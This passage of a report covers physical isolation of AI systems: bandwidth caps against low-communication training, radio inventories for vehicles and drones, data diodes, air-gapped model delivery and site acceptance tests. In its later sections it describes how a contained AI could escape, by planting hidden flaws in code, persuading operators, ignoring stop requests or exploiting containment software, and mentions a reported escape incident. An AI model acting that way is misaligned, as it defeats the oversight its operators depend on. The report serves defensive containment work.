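| Every 100 steps, uncompressed | 86% | 6% | 0.05% |
| Every 100 steps, compressed 4 times | 96% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Every 500 steps, compressed 4 times | 99% | 56% | 1% |
| Every 500 steps, compressed 146 times | Almost 100% | 98% | 27% |

The calculation leaves out two complications. Averaging among $n$ sites arranged in a ring multiplies the traffic by $2(n-1)/n$, which is 1 for two sites and approaches 2 as $n$ grows. But chips can keep computing during an exchange, which can at most double the percentages in the table.

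In the fourth row, a run at 8 Mbit/s takes about 100 times as long, which matches the slowdown that Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider prohibitive. In the last row, however, it takes less than four times as long, which a determined government might accept. That row combines the interval from the MIRI test with the strongest compression reported for a large run, and a model trained this way might be noticeably worse. It also assumes that each pod can hold a full copy of everything needed for training. Still, the same cap can be nearly prohibitive or merely inconvenient depending on the training method, so its effect depends on research that the inspector doesn't control.

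### Training over slow links

Most of this research builds on DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. The chips form $M$ groups, and each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. Each then reports how far its weights have moved from the shared starting point. If $\theta_{\text{old}}$ is the starting point and $\theta_m$ the weights of group $m$, the average change is

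$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\theta_{\text{old}} - \theta_m)$$

The system treats $\Delta$ as a gradient and uses it to update the shared model. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the weights in fragments at different times, which also lowers peak traffic.

In the MIRI test, the original DiLoCo method reduced total traffic between the servers from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The monitor still detected it, because each exchange caused a spike of 150 to 200 MB per second. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since Streaming DiLoCo was designed to smooth out such spikes. A cap on hourly volume would be more reliable than an alert triggered by spikes.

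*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) also lets the groups work at different speeds. A central program merges the fragments from whichever groups have sent them, so no group has to wait for a slow or broken one. The Google team simulated training a 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centres, with each step taking one second. To keep the chips computing 95% of the time, ordinary training needed 198 Gbit/s, while the new method needed 0.84 Gbit/s with updates compressed to 4 bits per number.

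The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s (Douillard, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). Training ran at about the same speed as when all the chips were in one data centre. Ordinary training over the same links was more than ten times slower, although the team acknowledges that a company planning such a run would have reserved more bandwidth. In separate tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, the team's method gave an average accuracy of 64.1%, slightly below the 64.4% from ordinary training.

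Other groups have worked with ordinary internet connections. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens by participants who could join and leave freely, with updates compressed by a factor of more than 146. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested even slower links with a much smaller model. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) used a simulation to estimate what a large model would need.

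| Work | Parameters | Link | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* | 1.5 billion | 100–200 Mbit/s | Chips busy 45–82% of the time with one variant; 1% with ordinary training |
| *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, simulated links | 5 billion | 0.84 Gbit/s | Chips busy 95% of the time |
| *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, real run | 12 billion | 2–5 Gbit/s | About as fast as in one data centre |
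| *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining*, simulated | 70 billion | About 10 Gbit/s | Chips busy over 80% of the time |
| *Covenant-72B* | 72 billion | Ordinary internet links | Quality competitive with centrally trained models of similar scale |

These results make it hard to treat distance between data centres as a safeguard. A link of a few gigabits per second is now enough to join several sites in one training run, at least for models of moderate size. If an agreement limited only the number of chips in each building, a developer could stay under the limit at every site and still train a large model across them.

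They are less threatening to a strict cap on small pods. The bandwidth needed grows roughly in proportion to model size, so a trillion-parameter model would need about 170 Gbit/s under the same conditions as the 5-billion-parameter simulation. With 10-second steps, it would need about 17 Gbit/s, which is 17 times Lucid's cap and about 2,000 times the 8 Mbit/s limit.

The number of groups also matters. Lucid estimates that a three-month frontier run would occupy about 440 pods, while Google's tests used at most 16 groups. With a 2-billion-parameter model, moving from 8 groups to 16 left the average score on text tasks unchanged but lowered the score on image tasks from 37.6 to 33.6. The Google team expects larger models and more training data to reduce this loss. It is unclear whether that would be enough for hundreds of groups.

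Compression also has limits. In Google's tests, sending 4 bits per number instead of 16 increased the model's error by only 0.09%, but sending 2 bits increased it by 32%. *Covenant-72B* reports a much higher compression factor, so this limit isn't general. Researchers are still making progress. *SPICE* (2026) reports that sending fewer numbers to more partners can produce a better model than sending more to fewer.

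Another method under research splits the model's layers between distant machines, so that none has to hold the whole model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) notes that as models grow, this method needs less communication relative to computation. Doubling the width of a layer roughly doubles the data it sends out for each token, but quadruples the calculations inside it. A cap that works against today's models could therefore be less effective against larger ones. Lucid's random routing is aimed at this kind of training, so it is worth testing even if the estimates for it are too optimistic.

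### The export threshold of 2022

The United States has already tried to restrict AI training partly by limiting exports of chips with fast links. In October 2022 it began requiring a licence to export advanced chips to China if they reached both a processing power threshold, which DIGITIMES gives as 4,800 TOPS (a measure of operations per second), and a total data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second in and out of the chip.

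The idea of limiting links between chips had a technical basis. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) says that data-centre chips differ from consumer ones mainly in communicating much faster with each other, and gives a speed of 900 gigabytes per second for NVIDIA's H100. But it notes that large-scale training on chips with slow links might be possible, though substantially slower and more expensive.

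NVIDIA responded by designing chips for the Chinese market that stayed below the transfer threshold. The A800 and H800 kept most of the processing power of the A100 and H100 but communicated at 400 gigabytes per second. These chips were legal, and their slower communication made little difference to training. Each exchange took about one and a half times as long as it would on a chip at the threshold, but engineers could partly offset the delay by arranging the work differently. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, on which R1 is based.

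In October 2023 BIS, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, removed the transfer rate from the rule. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the agency believed the redesigned chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". A chip now needed a licence if it exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new one for performance density, which is processing power relative to chip size. Mondaq reports that the density threshold was meant to stop buyers from getting the same total power by combining more of the smaller chips. Export Compliance Daily reports that officials expected it to cover the A800 and H800.

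Bandwidth limits might still work. The export threshold was only slightly below what the best chips offered, while the limit in the MIRI prototype is 600,000 times lower than the export threshold. Nobody could meet such a limit with a minor redesign and still train normally. The export rule also had no inspectors who could check how buyers connected the chips.

The precedent does show that a published threshold becomes a design target. NVIDIA changed the one property the rule limited and left the rest of the chip nearly as useful as before. A developer under a verification agreement would have the same incentive to find training methods that stay below the cap, and the DiLoCo results suggest that there are many to find. Limits on the number of chips and the amount of memory in each pod make this harder, because the developer then has to get around several restrictions at once.

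The cap would also need regular revision. The US government took a year to correct its own rule, even though it didn't need anyone else's consent. The parties to an international agreement would all have to accept a lower cap, including any that had already learned to train under the old one. They could make this easier by agreeing at the start on a review schedule and on test results that would automatically lower the cap. However, they couldn't lower it indefinitely, because the pods would still have to send users their answers.

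## Limiting robots, vehicles, drones and industrial plants

A data centre stays in one place, so its operator can shield a room and count the cables that leave it. A bus, a delivery robot or a drone moves through surroundings that nobody can shield, and it usually comes with several radios built in. An industrial plant does stay put, but its pumps and tanks may be spread over a whole town, with a mobile modem at each site. The operator therefore has to limit communication on the machine itself, in four steps:

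1. List every transmitter, receiver, SIM card and service port, including those that nobody uses.
2. Remove or disconnect whatever the machine can work without.
3. Replace the remaining radio links with cables where the machine's movement allows it.
4. Decide what the machine does when its last link fails, and build that behaviour into the machine.

### Taking a radio inventory

The inventory should start from the circuit boards, because the manual may list only the radios that customers use. Many chips include Wi-Fi or Bluetooth even if the product doesn't need it.

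| Path | Direction | What the operator loses by removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile modem and SIM card | Both | Remote updates, diagnostics and tracking |
| Wi-Fi and Bluetooth | Both | Quick transfers at the depot |
| Satellite navigation receiver | In | Position outdoors |
| Service port | Both | Repairs and updates by cable |
| Charging cable | Both, on many electric vehicles | Charging, unless the charger works without data |
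| Cameras and microphones | In | The machine's view of its surroundings |

A satellite receiver can't transmit, but a false signal can mislead it. Someone can also influence an AI system through its camera, because a system that reads text can take instructions from a sign.

Scanning for radio signals can miss a mobile modem, because it normally listens for a base station before it transmits and so may stay silent in a shielded test room. Testers can provide a small test network for it to find, or open the casing and look for the modem.

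Taking out the SIM card may not be enough either, since some modems have one soldered in. Disconnecting the antenna only weakens the signal. If the loss is 30 dB, a modem that could reach a mast 5 km away in open country can still reach one about 160 m away. Removing the modem or cutting its power is much safer.

A robot can communicate by physically carrying stored data. If it takes ten minutes to carry 1 TB to a place with a network, the average transfer rate is 13 gigabits per second, faster than most office connections. Removing every radio therefore doesn't isolate a robot that can travel freely. The operator also has to limit where it goes, how much it can store, or what it can plug into.

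### What Ruter found in its buses

In the summer of 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding region, tested two electric buses inside a mountain: a new one from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (electrive, 2025) reports that the site was a disused mine, which kept out mobile networks and other interference.

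Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes concerns that the cameras might send images out and that someone might use the supplier's access to the control systems to affect the bus. The cameras had no internet connection. ScandAsia's *Oslo transit authority tests cyber risks in Chinese electric buses* explains that the VDL bus could not receive software updates by radio, so technicians had to plug in to change its systems.

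The Yutong bus could receive software updates remotely. Through a Romanian SIM card, the manufacturer had access to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. Experts also found flaws in an update platform that Yutong and other companies use. The provider has since fixed them, but they show that others besides the manufacturer may be able to misuse such a link.

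Yutong disputes the conclusion, saying in Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* that it sends updates only with the operator's approval and that they affect comfort, interface and diagnostic functions but not vehicle control. Even if this is accurate, only the company's own software and procedures enforce these restrictions.

Ruter's finding is also narrower than some of the coverage suggested. Ruter found a path that someone could misuse but did not report that anyone had. According to electrive, a German outlet went further and claimed that 850 Yutong buses in Norway could be stopped from China. The comparison between the two makes is weak because Ruter tested one bus of each and the VDL was older. A newer VDL might have had a mobile link too.

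The Yutong bus has only one path between the outside world and its critical functions, which makes it easy to isolate. Ruter decided to keep this path but put a firewall on it and delay incoming signals, so that staff can examine an update before it reaches the bus. This preserves remote diagnostics, but what the firewall blocks depends on how it is configured. Staff may also learn little from examining an update, since it is hard to work out everything that finished software can do.

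Ruter hasn't published what removing the link would cost, but a rough estimate is possible. If a technician needs an hour to update each bus by cable, four updates a year for 850 buses would take 3,400 hours. That is about two full-time jobs, a modest number for a fleet this size. The delay may be a bigger problem, because four technicians working eight hours a day would need about 27 days to install an urgent fix on every bus. The operator would also lose early warnings of faults between visits to the depot.

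Removing the link will probably get harder. Ruter compares the functions of today's buses to those of a 2016 car and expects the risk to grow with driver assistance and autonomy. It wants requirements in place before the next generation of buses arrives with more interconnected systems. If the same modem receives maps for an automated driving system and updates for the brakes, an operator can no longer cut off one without the other.

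### Drones on a fibre

A drone can use an optical fibre instead of a control radio. It unwinds the fibre from an onboard spool as it flies, so it doesn't have to drag the whole length through the air. Russian and Ukrainian forces have used such drones widely since 2024. Because the control link uses no radio, enemy forces can't jam it or trace its signal to the drone or its pilot. The drone's motors and electronics still give off weak electromagnetic noise, and people can still see and hear it.

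The range depends mainly on the weight of the fibre and its spool. Coated fibre a quarter of a millimetre thick weighs about 70 grams per kilometre, so 20 km adds 1.4 kg, excluding the spool. The light loses about 7 dB over that distance, which ordinary long-distance fibre equipment can tolerate.

The fibre can also snag on a tree or break when a vehicle drives over it. If each kilometre had an independent 2% chance of a break, a 5 km flight would keep its link 90% of the time and a 20 km flight only 67%. The drone usually can't wind the fibre back in, so the fibre stays on the ground after the flight.

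Inspection drones and ground robots can stay attached to a base station by a shorter cable that also supplies power. The cable limits where the machine can go, which keeps it from carrying data away. But the power has to travel through metal, which can also carry unintended signals.

A fibre-optic cable restricts who can communicate with a drone, but barely limits how much data they can exchange with it. An operator who wants to cap the volume of data also needs a rate limiter at the ground end.

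The limit on who can communicate holds only if the drone has no other radio. A mobile modem, a Wi-Fi chip in the flight computer or a backup control receiver could each bypass the fibre. But the United States and the European Union require many drones to broadcast their identity and position when they fly outdoors, so a drone without any transmitter may be legal only indoors, in certain designated areas or under an exemption. A separate transmitter that gets its position from its own receiver and has no data connection to the AI system could meet such a requirement without letting the AI control the broadcast.

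A fibre also doesn't limit what an AI system on board a drone can do by itself. If the fibre breaks, a remote pilot loses control, but an onboard AI system can keep steering the drone. The operator therefore has to decide beforehand whether the drone should land, return or carry on.

### One-way separation at nuclear plants

Operators of industrial plants usually worry more about commands reaching their operational technology, the computers that control pumps, valves and other physical equipment, than about data leaving it. Many US nuclear plants isolate their most safety-critical networks with either an air gap or a data diode, which lets readings out but nothing in.

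The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) doesn't strictly require this separation, although the security entrepreneur Erik Vaughan says it does. The NRC's original cybersecurity guide, Regulatory Guide 5.71, offers one approach that its staff accept and allows plants to use others that satisfy the regulations. *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), a draft of a newer NRC guide, confirms that such guides aren't binding. However, each plant must describe its protection in a cybersecurity plan, so a plant that includes a diode in its plan can't quietly replace it with a firewall.

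The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, describes a way for a plant to share its readings. The design separates the systems that operate the plant from those for maintenance, monitoring and diagnostics, and sends data from the first to the second through one-way techniques or analogue interfaces. An analogue interface can, for example, represent a temperature as the strength of an electric current, with an amplifier that passes the signal only outwards. Remote specialists or an AI system can then watch for faults but cannot operate the controls.

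A single wireless device on the protected network can undo this protection, because an attacker may be able to reach the network through the device's radio and bypass the diode. The NRC asked Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, to study the risks of adding wireless devices to networks behind a diode or an air gap. The radio inventory has to cover every replacement part, since a newer version of a sensor may include a radio that the old one lacked.

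Developers of new reactors have reasons to want more connections. Sandia National Laboratories' *Test Platform Survey and Wireless Test Requirements Outline* (2024) describes work to help them lower costs with wireless technology and to examine uses such as remote operation. Operators can monitor a reactor remotely through a data diode that only lets data out, but they can't run the reactor that way because commands have to come in.

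The rules may also become more flexible. In June 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* proposed moving from prescriptive requirements to ones based on performance and risk, including for cybersecurity. It is unclear how much this would change the use of diodes, because plants can already propose other methods. A performance-based rule suits reactors of very different designs, but an inspector can confirm that a diode has no return fibre more easily than they can assess an argument that a software barrier performs equally well.

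### AI in other plants

Few other plants face rules as strict as those for reactors. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance for any operator that adds AI to operational technology. It favors designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system and the AI system has no standing access to the plant.

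This resembles one-way separation but doesn't have to be physical. On an ordinary network, a computer that opens a connection to send data also receives replies through it. An attacker who controls the AI system at the other end could use those replies to attack the sender. A data diode prevents this kind of attack.

Pushing data out of the plant's network works well if the AI only gives advice. In a fictional example from the guidance, an AI system predicts generator failures 30 days in advance. With that much notice, the prediction can reach a technician as an ordinary work order, and nothing has to flow back in. The data still needs protection, because an attacker who collects enough operational data can plan a more precise attack.

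An AI system that adjusts a valve every second needs a way to send commands. An operator can run it inside the plant and use a data diode to keep outsiders away, but the diode doesn't protect the valve from the AI. CISA and its partners advise limiting such control unless a person is involved, and say language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions. They also want plants to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. A mechanical relief valve that opens at a set pressure adds protection that software can't switch off.

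Some equipment now has built-in AI that needs the internet to work. The guidance tells operators to ask suppliers whether the product can run on site without continuous access, and to get control over when its AI features are on. Asking before buying makes sense because the device may stop working if the operator later disconnects it.

### The modems in the water systems

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers hit the operational technology of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The state's IT agency confirmed this in a statement (Vicens, 2026, *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’*). The water plant in Braham went offline, and the city asked residents to use as little water as possible until treatment resumed. *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Plymouth had problems with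 cellular communications at two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations, but kept them running manually.

Minnesota hasn't disclosed how the attackers got in, so their use of cellular modems isn't officially confirmed. But on 30 July CISA (2026) warned of a sharp rise in attacks on the small industrial computers that control water equipment, and said the targets included cellular modems. Operators, suppliers or contractors had installed these modems, sometimes without documenting them. Even utilities with mature security could have missed them, because a utility usually scans the internet addresses it knows about, and a modem may get its address from the mobile network.

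Attackers locked operators out of their own equipment by changing passwords and network addresses. *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota* (Turan, 2026) reports that the wider series of attacks disrupted facilities in at least seven states, and that the effects included pressure loss and flooding. WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* reports that the FBI also found similar network set-ups, supplied by third parties, at several victims. If a contractor leaves the same modem exposed at 20 utilities, an attacker can target all 20 with the effort of targeting one, so utilities should ask their contractors what they installed as well as checking for themselves.

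CISA recommends disconnecting the controllers from the internet and routing any remote access through a gateway or an encrypted connection. Such a connection is much safer than direct exposure, but it is another software barrier. A utility that needs remote access only for maintenance could put a physical switch on the modem's power supply. If staff turned the modem on for two hours a month, attackers could reach it less than 0.3% of the time. But someone would have to visit the site to turn it on, which defeats much of the purpose of remote access at an unattended pumping station.

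Small utilities use remote access because they don't have enough people to visit every site. The security firm Tenable points out that they also typically lack dedicated security staff and have tight budgets, according to Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026). A utility like this would have to hire more people if it disconnected everything. Even so, Plymouth kept its system running only because its staff could operate it by hand.

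### Losing the remote off switch

Cutting a machine's communication link keeps attackers out, but it also blocks urgent fixes, fault warnings and stop commands. The stop command may matter most if an AI system controls the machine, because people may need it to interrupt unexpected behaviour.

A remote stop can also become a target. The Hacker News reports that shortly before the Minnesota attacks, US agencies expanded a warning about a separate campaign by Iranian-affiliated attackers. Those attackers had disabled shutdown and alarm logic and changed what operators saw on their screens. An operator who uses one connection for both control and emergency shutdown could lose both at once.

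A machine that runs only while it receives a permission signal will stop whenever the link fails, whereas one that runs until it receives a stop command will keep going. The permission signal requires a receiver on the machine but no way to send data out. The signal should include a code that proves its origin and changes each time, so that an attacker can't record it and play it back. The receiver should also cut the motor's power directly, because an AI system could ignore a stop request that went through its own computer.

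The drawback is that anyone with a jammer can stop the machine, and so can ordinary interference. Suppose a control station sends ten signals a second and 5% of them are lost at random. A vehicle that stops after three lost signals in a row would stop by mistake about four times an hour. Waiting for five would reduce this to about once in 94 hours and add less than 3 m to the stopping distance at 50 km/h. Real interruptions often last longer, such as when a vehicle drives under a bridge, so the operator would have to measure them on the actual route.

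Stopping is unsafe for some machines. A drone that cuts its motors falls, and a water system that stops its pumps loses pressure. In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold up the control rods, so a loss of power drops the rods into the core and ends the chain reaction. But the fuel keeps producing heat and needs cooling long afterwards. When such a machine loses its link, the machine or people on site must be able to carry out a safe sequence of actions without outside help.

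| Setting | Link that remains | Updates | Monitoring | Who or what can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yutong buses under Ruter's plan | Mobile link with a firewall and delay | By radio, after inspection | Continues | The driver |
| Drone on a fibre | Two-way fibre | On the ground | Continues until the fibre breaks | The pilot, or a preset response if the fibre breaks |
| Nuclear plant with an outward diode | Readings out only | Staff carry them in | Continues from outside | Staff and automatic systems in the plant |
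| Water system following CISA's advice | Remote access through a gateway | Through the gateway or on site | Through the gateway | Staff on site or through the gateway |

The nuclear plant has the strongest protection against outside commands. This is also the least convenient arrangement, but it works because trained operators are always there. The water systems have too few people to replace their remote links, so they have to accept a weaker barrier and prepare to work without those links. CISA and its partners from Australia, Britain and Canada advised operators on 28 July to plan and practise running essential services in isolation, according to Help Net Security. Adding AI makes that practice more important, because staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to run the equipment manually.

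Ruter can put a firewall on the manufacturer's connection without worrying about losing remote shutdown, because a driver can stop the bus. A driverless bus or delivery robot would have no driver or operator on site, so whoever runs it would need a separate receiver for the permission signal and a safe way for the vehicle to stop in traffic when that signal ends.

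## Operating and testing an isolated system

An isolated system still needs contact with the outside once it is running. Someone has to bring in models and security updates, repair broken parts, and take the answers to the people who need them. Each of these jobs temporarily opens the barrier, so its strength depends on daily routine as well as on how well it was built.

### Carrying a model in by hand

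Suppose a developer delivers a 2 TB model to a site with a full air gap. A careful transfer takes seven steps:

1. The developer calculates a hash of each file, a short number that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and signs the list of hashes with a secret key.
2. Staff encrypt the files and copy them to new drives. The decryption key travels separately.
3. Two people carry the drives to the site in sealed containers and record the serial numbers at both ends.
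4. At the entrance, a computer connected to neither network decrypts the files, checks the signature and the hashes, and scans for malicious software.
5. Staff install the model on a test machine inside and run a set of prompts for which the developer has supplied the expected answers.
6. If the answers match, staff move the model to the working machines and log who brought it, who approved it and when.
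7. Staff destroy the drives or lock them up inside the site.

At 500 megabytes per second, reading or writing 2 TB once takes about 67 minutes. The procedure needs at least five such passes, which take more than five hours, not including travel and paperwork. This is acceptable for a new model every few months but tedious for small software updates, which need most of the same checks.

The signature proves that nobody has changed the files since the developer signed them, provided the site already has the developer's public key to check it with. If that key arrives on the same drive, someone who replaced the files could have replaced the key too. A valid signature also doesn't show that the files are harmless, because an attacker may have altered them before the developer signed.

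Virus scanning has a similar gap, because no scanner can tell whether the numbers in a model will make it misbehave on a particular prompt. The test in step 5 catches a damaged file or the wrong version, but it would miss a model that misbehaves only on prompts outside the test set. Some older model file formats can also contain code that runs when a computer loads the file, so the site should accept only formats that hold only data.

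The computer at the entrance briefly holds a readable copy of the weights, so staff have to guard it as strictly as the machines inside. The drives used for transfers need the same care afterwards, because a cap on network traffic doesn't help if someone takes a drive home by mistake. Overwriting a flash drive doesn't reliably erase it, because the drive keeps spare memory that ordinary commands can't reach. Physically destroying drives that have held weights is safer. There is a case for keeping drives that brought in software inside for a year or so, since investigators may later need to see exactly what came in.

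### Air-gapped models in government

Governments already run commercial AI models this way. In January 2025 OpenAI announced an agreement to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for use by scientists there and at two other US nuclear weapons laboratories. Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network later that year. Vox reported that OpenAI staff delivered the model's weights in locked briefcases.

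Microsoft had done something similar on a larger scale. In May 2024 it said it had put GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, on a cloud for US intelligence agencies that has no connection to the internet. William Chappell, the executive responsible, told Bloomberg that the work had taken 18 months and that about 10,000 people could in principle use the model. The model could read users' files but did not learn from them. If it had, it could have revealed one team's secrets to another within the isolated network.

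Google sells an isolated system called Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped. It consists of servers in the customer's own building that, according to Google, never need a connection to the company or the internet, even for management. Customers have been able to run Gemini models on them since 2025. The customer, or a contractor it trusts, has to do much of the work that Google's engineers would do remotely in an ordinary cloud.

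In all three arrangements, users give up current information, because the model can draw only on its training data and what people have since carried in. It can't search the web or use an outside service to check a claim or run a calculation. The developer also can't see how people use the model, so it can't spot misuse or a recurring fault unless the site sends out a report.

Security fixes reach an isolated system late. If a site brings in updates once a month and spends three days checking them, a fix waits 18 days on average and up to about 33. A working attack can appear in that time. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web programs include. The flaw let attackers run their own code by sending malicious compressed data. Brotli's developers released corrected versions on 21 October. The next day, researchers at the security firm Imperva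 reported that they had used the flaw to run code on a popular web platform, according to Diario TI.

An air gap reduces this risk because outsiders can't send anything to the site. It doesn't help if the attacker is an AI system inside, which could send malicious data to other services on the same network. Some of those services may be part of the containment. Envoy, the program underneath NVIDIA's Sentry gateway, includes Brotli, so an operator who relies on such a gateway would have to check its Brotli version. Versions 20 and earlier of Node.js, the affected web platform, will never get a fix, and isolated sites are likely to have old versions because every upgrade takes so much work.

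Connected sites were also vulnerable. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers fixed the underlying mistake in February without knowing it was a security flaw, and did not release a new version at the time.

### Paths that operation reopens

Removable media have carried attacks into isolated networks. In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop in the Middle East, and the malicious software spread to classified networks, as the deputy defence secretary William Lynn later disclosed. The usual remedy is to block every port except those on the scanning computer and accept only drives that the site has issued.

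A maintenance laptop is more dangerous than a drive because it runs its own programs. If a technician uses it on the internet on Monday and connects it to the isolated network on Tuesday, it can carry data both ways without anyone noticing. After the July attack on Hugging Face, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggested that risky tests might require flying engineers to the data centre to plug into the network there (Gold, 2026, *What went wrong*). This removes remote access, but each visit will create another temporary connection unless the engineers use laptops that never leave the site.

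The operator can't fully inspect the parts and software that suppliers provide. Buying spare parts early and choosing one at random for each repair makes it harder for an attacker to get a tampered part into a particular machine. Signed updates help protect the software, with the limits already described.

Temporary cables that get left in place are the most ordinary problem. A technician connects an isolated rack to an office network, meaning to spend ten minutes fetching a driver, then gets called away and forgets the cable. If each maintenance visit had a 1% chance of leaving a cable behind, the chance of at least one being left in a year of 50 visits would be about 39%. Operators can number temporary cables, check that each one is returned, and lock unused ports. An alarm that sounds whenever a port becomes active is better because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

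An isolated system also needs rules for visitors. When METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's monitoring in the summer of 2026, each sent one researcher. OpenAI staff accompanied both on site and gave them devices that "never left the premises", according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. These measures prevent most ways of copying files, but the researchers could still remember what they saw.

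### The person who reads the answer

An isolated AI system is useful only if somebody acts on its output. That person can go anywhere and use any network, so limits on cables don't apply to them. An employee who reads 20 pages a day takes in about 60 kilobytes of text, which is enough to contain a password, a research idea or an instruction.

An isolated AI system can affect a connected machine without deceiving anyone face to face. It could write a program with a hidden flaw, which an engineer then approves and installs on the other side of the air gap. Code is riskier than prose because a computer runs every line of a program, including lines that nobody understood, while a person who reads a paragraph decides what to do about it.

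Persuasion is harder to measure. In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI in text conversations with people who were sure they would not release it, and the first two let him out. He lost two of three later rounds and never published the conversations, so this is weak evidence about what an AI could do, but it does show that determination alone isn't a dependable safeguard.

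A fixed answer format limits what the AI can ask of a person. For example, a system that helps run a pumping station might only be able to pick one of eight repair plans that engineers wrote in advance. It can't propose a ninth plan, flatter the operator or include a web address. It could still pick the worst plan at the worst moment, so the engineers have to make sure that every plan is tolerable even when it is the wrong one. This format suits few research questions, because their possible answers usually can't be listed in advance.

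For free text and code, the operator can require two people to approve anything that leaves the site. Suppose 10% of harmful outputs are disguised too well for any reviewer to notice, and each reviewer independently catches 80% of the rest. One reviewer then misses

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 28\%$$

and two reviewers together miss

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2^2 = 13.6\%$$

Even ten reviewers would miss about 10%. The second reviewer should work without seeing the first one's verdict, since people tend to agree with a colleague who has already approved something.

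Two-person review protects better than one-person review against a bribed or manipulated employee, because an attacker has to win over two people. It is stronger still if their jobs are separate, and the person who talks to the AI all day shouldn't be the one who can carry a drive out. The main drawback is the time it takes. If a page of code takes ten minutes to check and both reviewers read every page, they can approve at most 48 pages in an eight-hour day. An operator would have to reserve two-person review for code, commands and data leaving the site, and let staff inside read ordinary answers without it.

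### An acceptance test

Before anyone loads a model, someone who didn't build the site should try to prove that its limits don't work. The example below has a data diode that brings data in and a separate link that lets 55 megabytes out per day, with a reserve of 5 megabytes for busy moments.

The testers start from the sockets rather than the drawings, which may be wrong, and follow each cable to its other end. They have to check every cable at the boundary, because a sample can't show that no stray cable exists. If a random sample of 300 connections contains no fault, the testers can be about 95% sure that fewer than 1% of all connections are faulty. In a hall with 10,000 connections, almost 100 could still be faulty.

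Testers record the radio signals in the room with the equipment off, then idle, then busy, and look for any new ones. They should also set up small test networks to prompt silent modems and Wi-Fi chips to transmit.

**Saturating the permitted link.** A machine inside sends data as fast as it can while an independent counter outside measures what arrives. The data is random so that compression can't distort the count. The test has to run for days because a limiter that works perfectly but starts with a full reserve would let out 5 MB in the first minute, which would extrapolate to 7.2 GB a day. Testers should also try very small messages. If the limiter counts only their contents, and each message has 20 bytes of content and 40 bytes of addressing data, three times as much data leaves as the limiter counts.

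To test the diode in the reverse direction, a tester transmits from the inside and measures the light at the outer end of the fibre. Sending an ordinary network request and getting no reply isn't enough, because a firewall setting could also prevent a reply.

Testers should cut the power to the limiter, restart it and overload it, checking each time that it fails closed, meaning that nothing passes until it is working again. Some network security devices are designed to connect their two sides directly when they lose power, so that a fault doesn't interrupt the service. That is sensible in an office, but in an isolated system it would let traffic through without any limit.

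**The emergency stop needs to be tested by triggering it.** Ji recommends a manual way to turn off a model's network access during risky tests. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI staff must halt a process if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert about it is false. But OpenAI's automatic stop failed during the escape of 20 September. Operators can find such a fault in advance only by staging a harmless violation without warning the staff on duty, and timing the response.

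| Claim | Test | Passing result | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the listed links leave the site | Trace every boundary cable from both ends | Each cable ends where the drawing shows | An active port or cable that nobody can explain |
| No equipment transmits by radio | Survey with equipment off, idle and busy; offer test networks | No new signals and no attempts to connect | A device joins a test network |
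| At most 55 MB a day leaves, plus the 5 MB reserve | Saturate the link for several days and count outside | No more than 60 MB in any 24 hours | A higher total, or a burst after each restart |
| The diode carries nothing out | Transmit from inside and measure light at the outer end | Nothing above the instrument's background level | Any measurable signal |
| The limiter fails closed | Cut its power, restart it and overload it | Nothing leaves until it works again | Traffic continues while it is off |
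| The emergency stop works | Stage a harmless violation without warning | The link goes dead within the agreed time | An alert appears, but the run continues |
| Altered files can't enter | Carry in a file with one changed bit and a harmless scanner-test file | Staff reject and log both | Either file reaches a machine inside |

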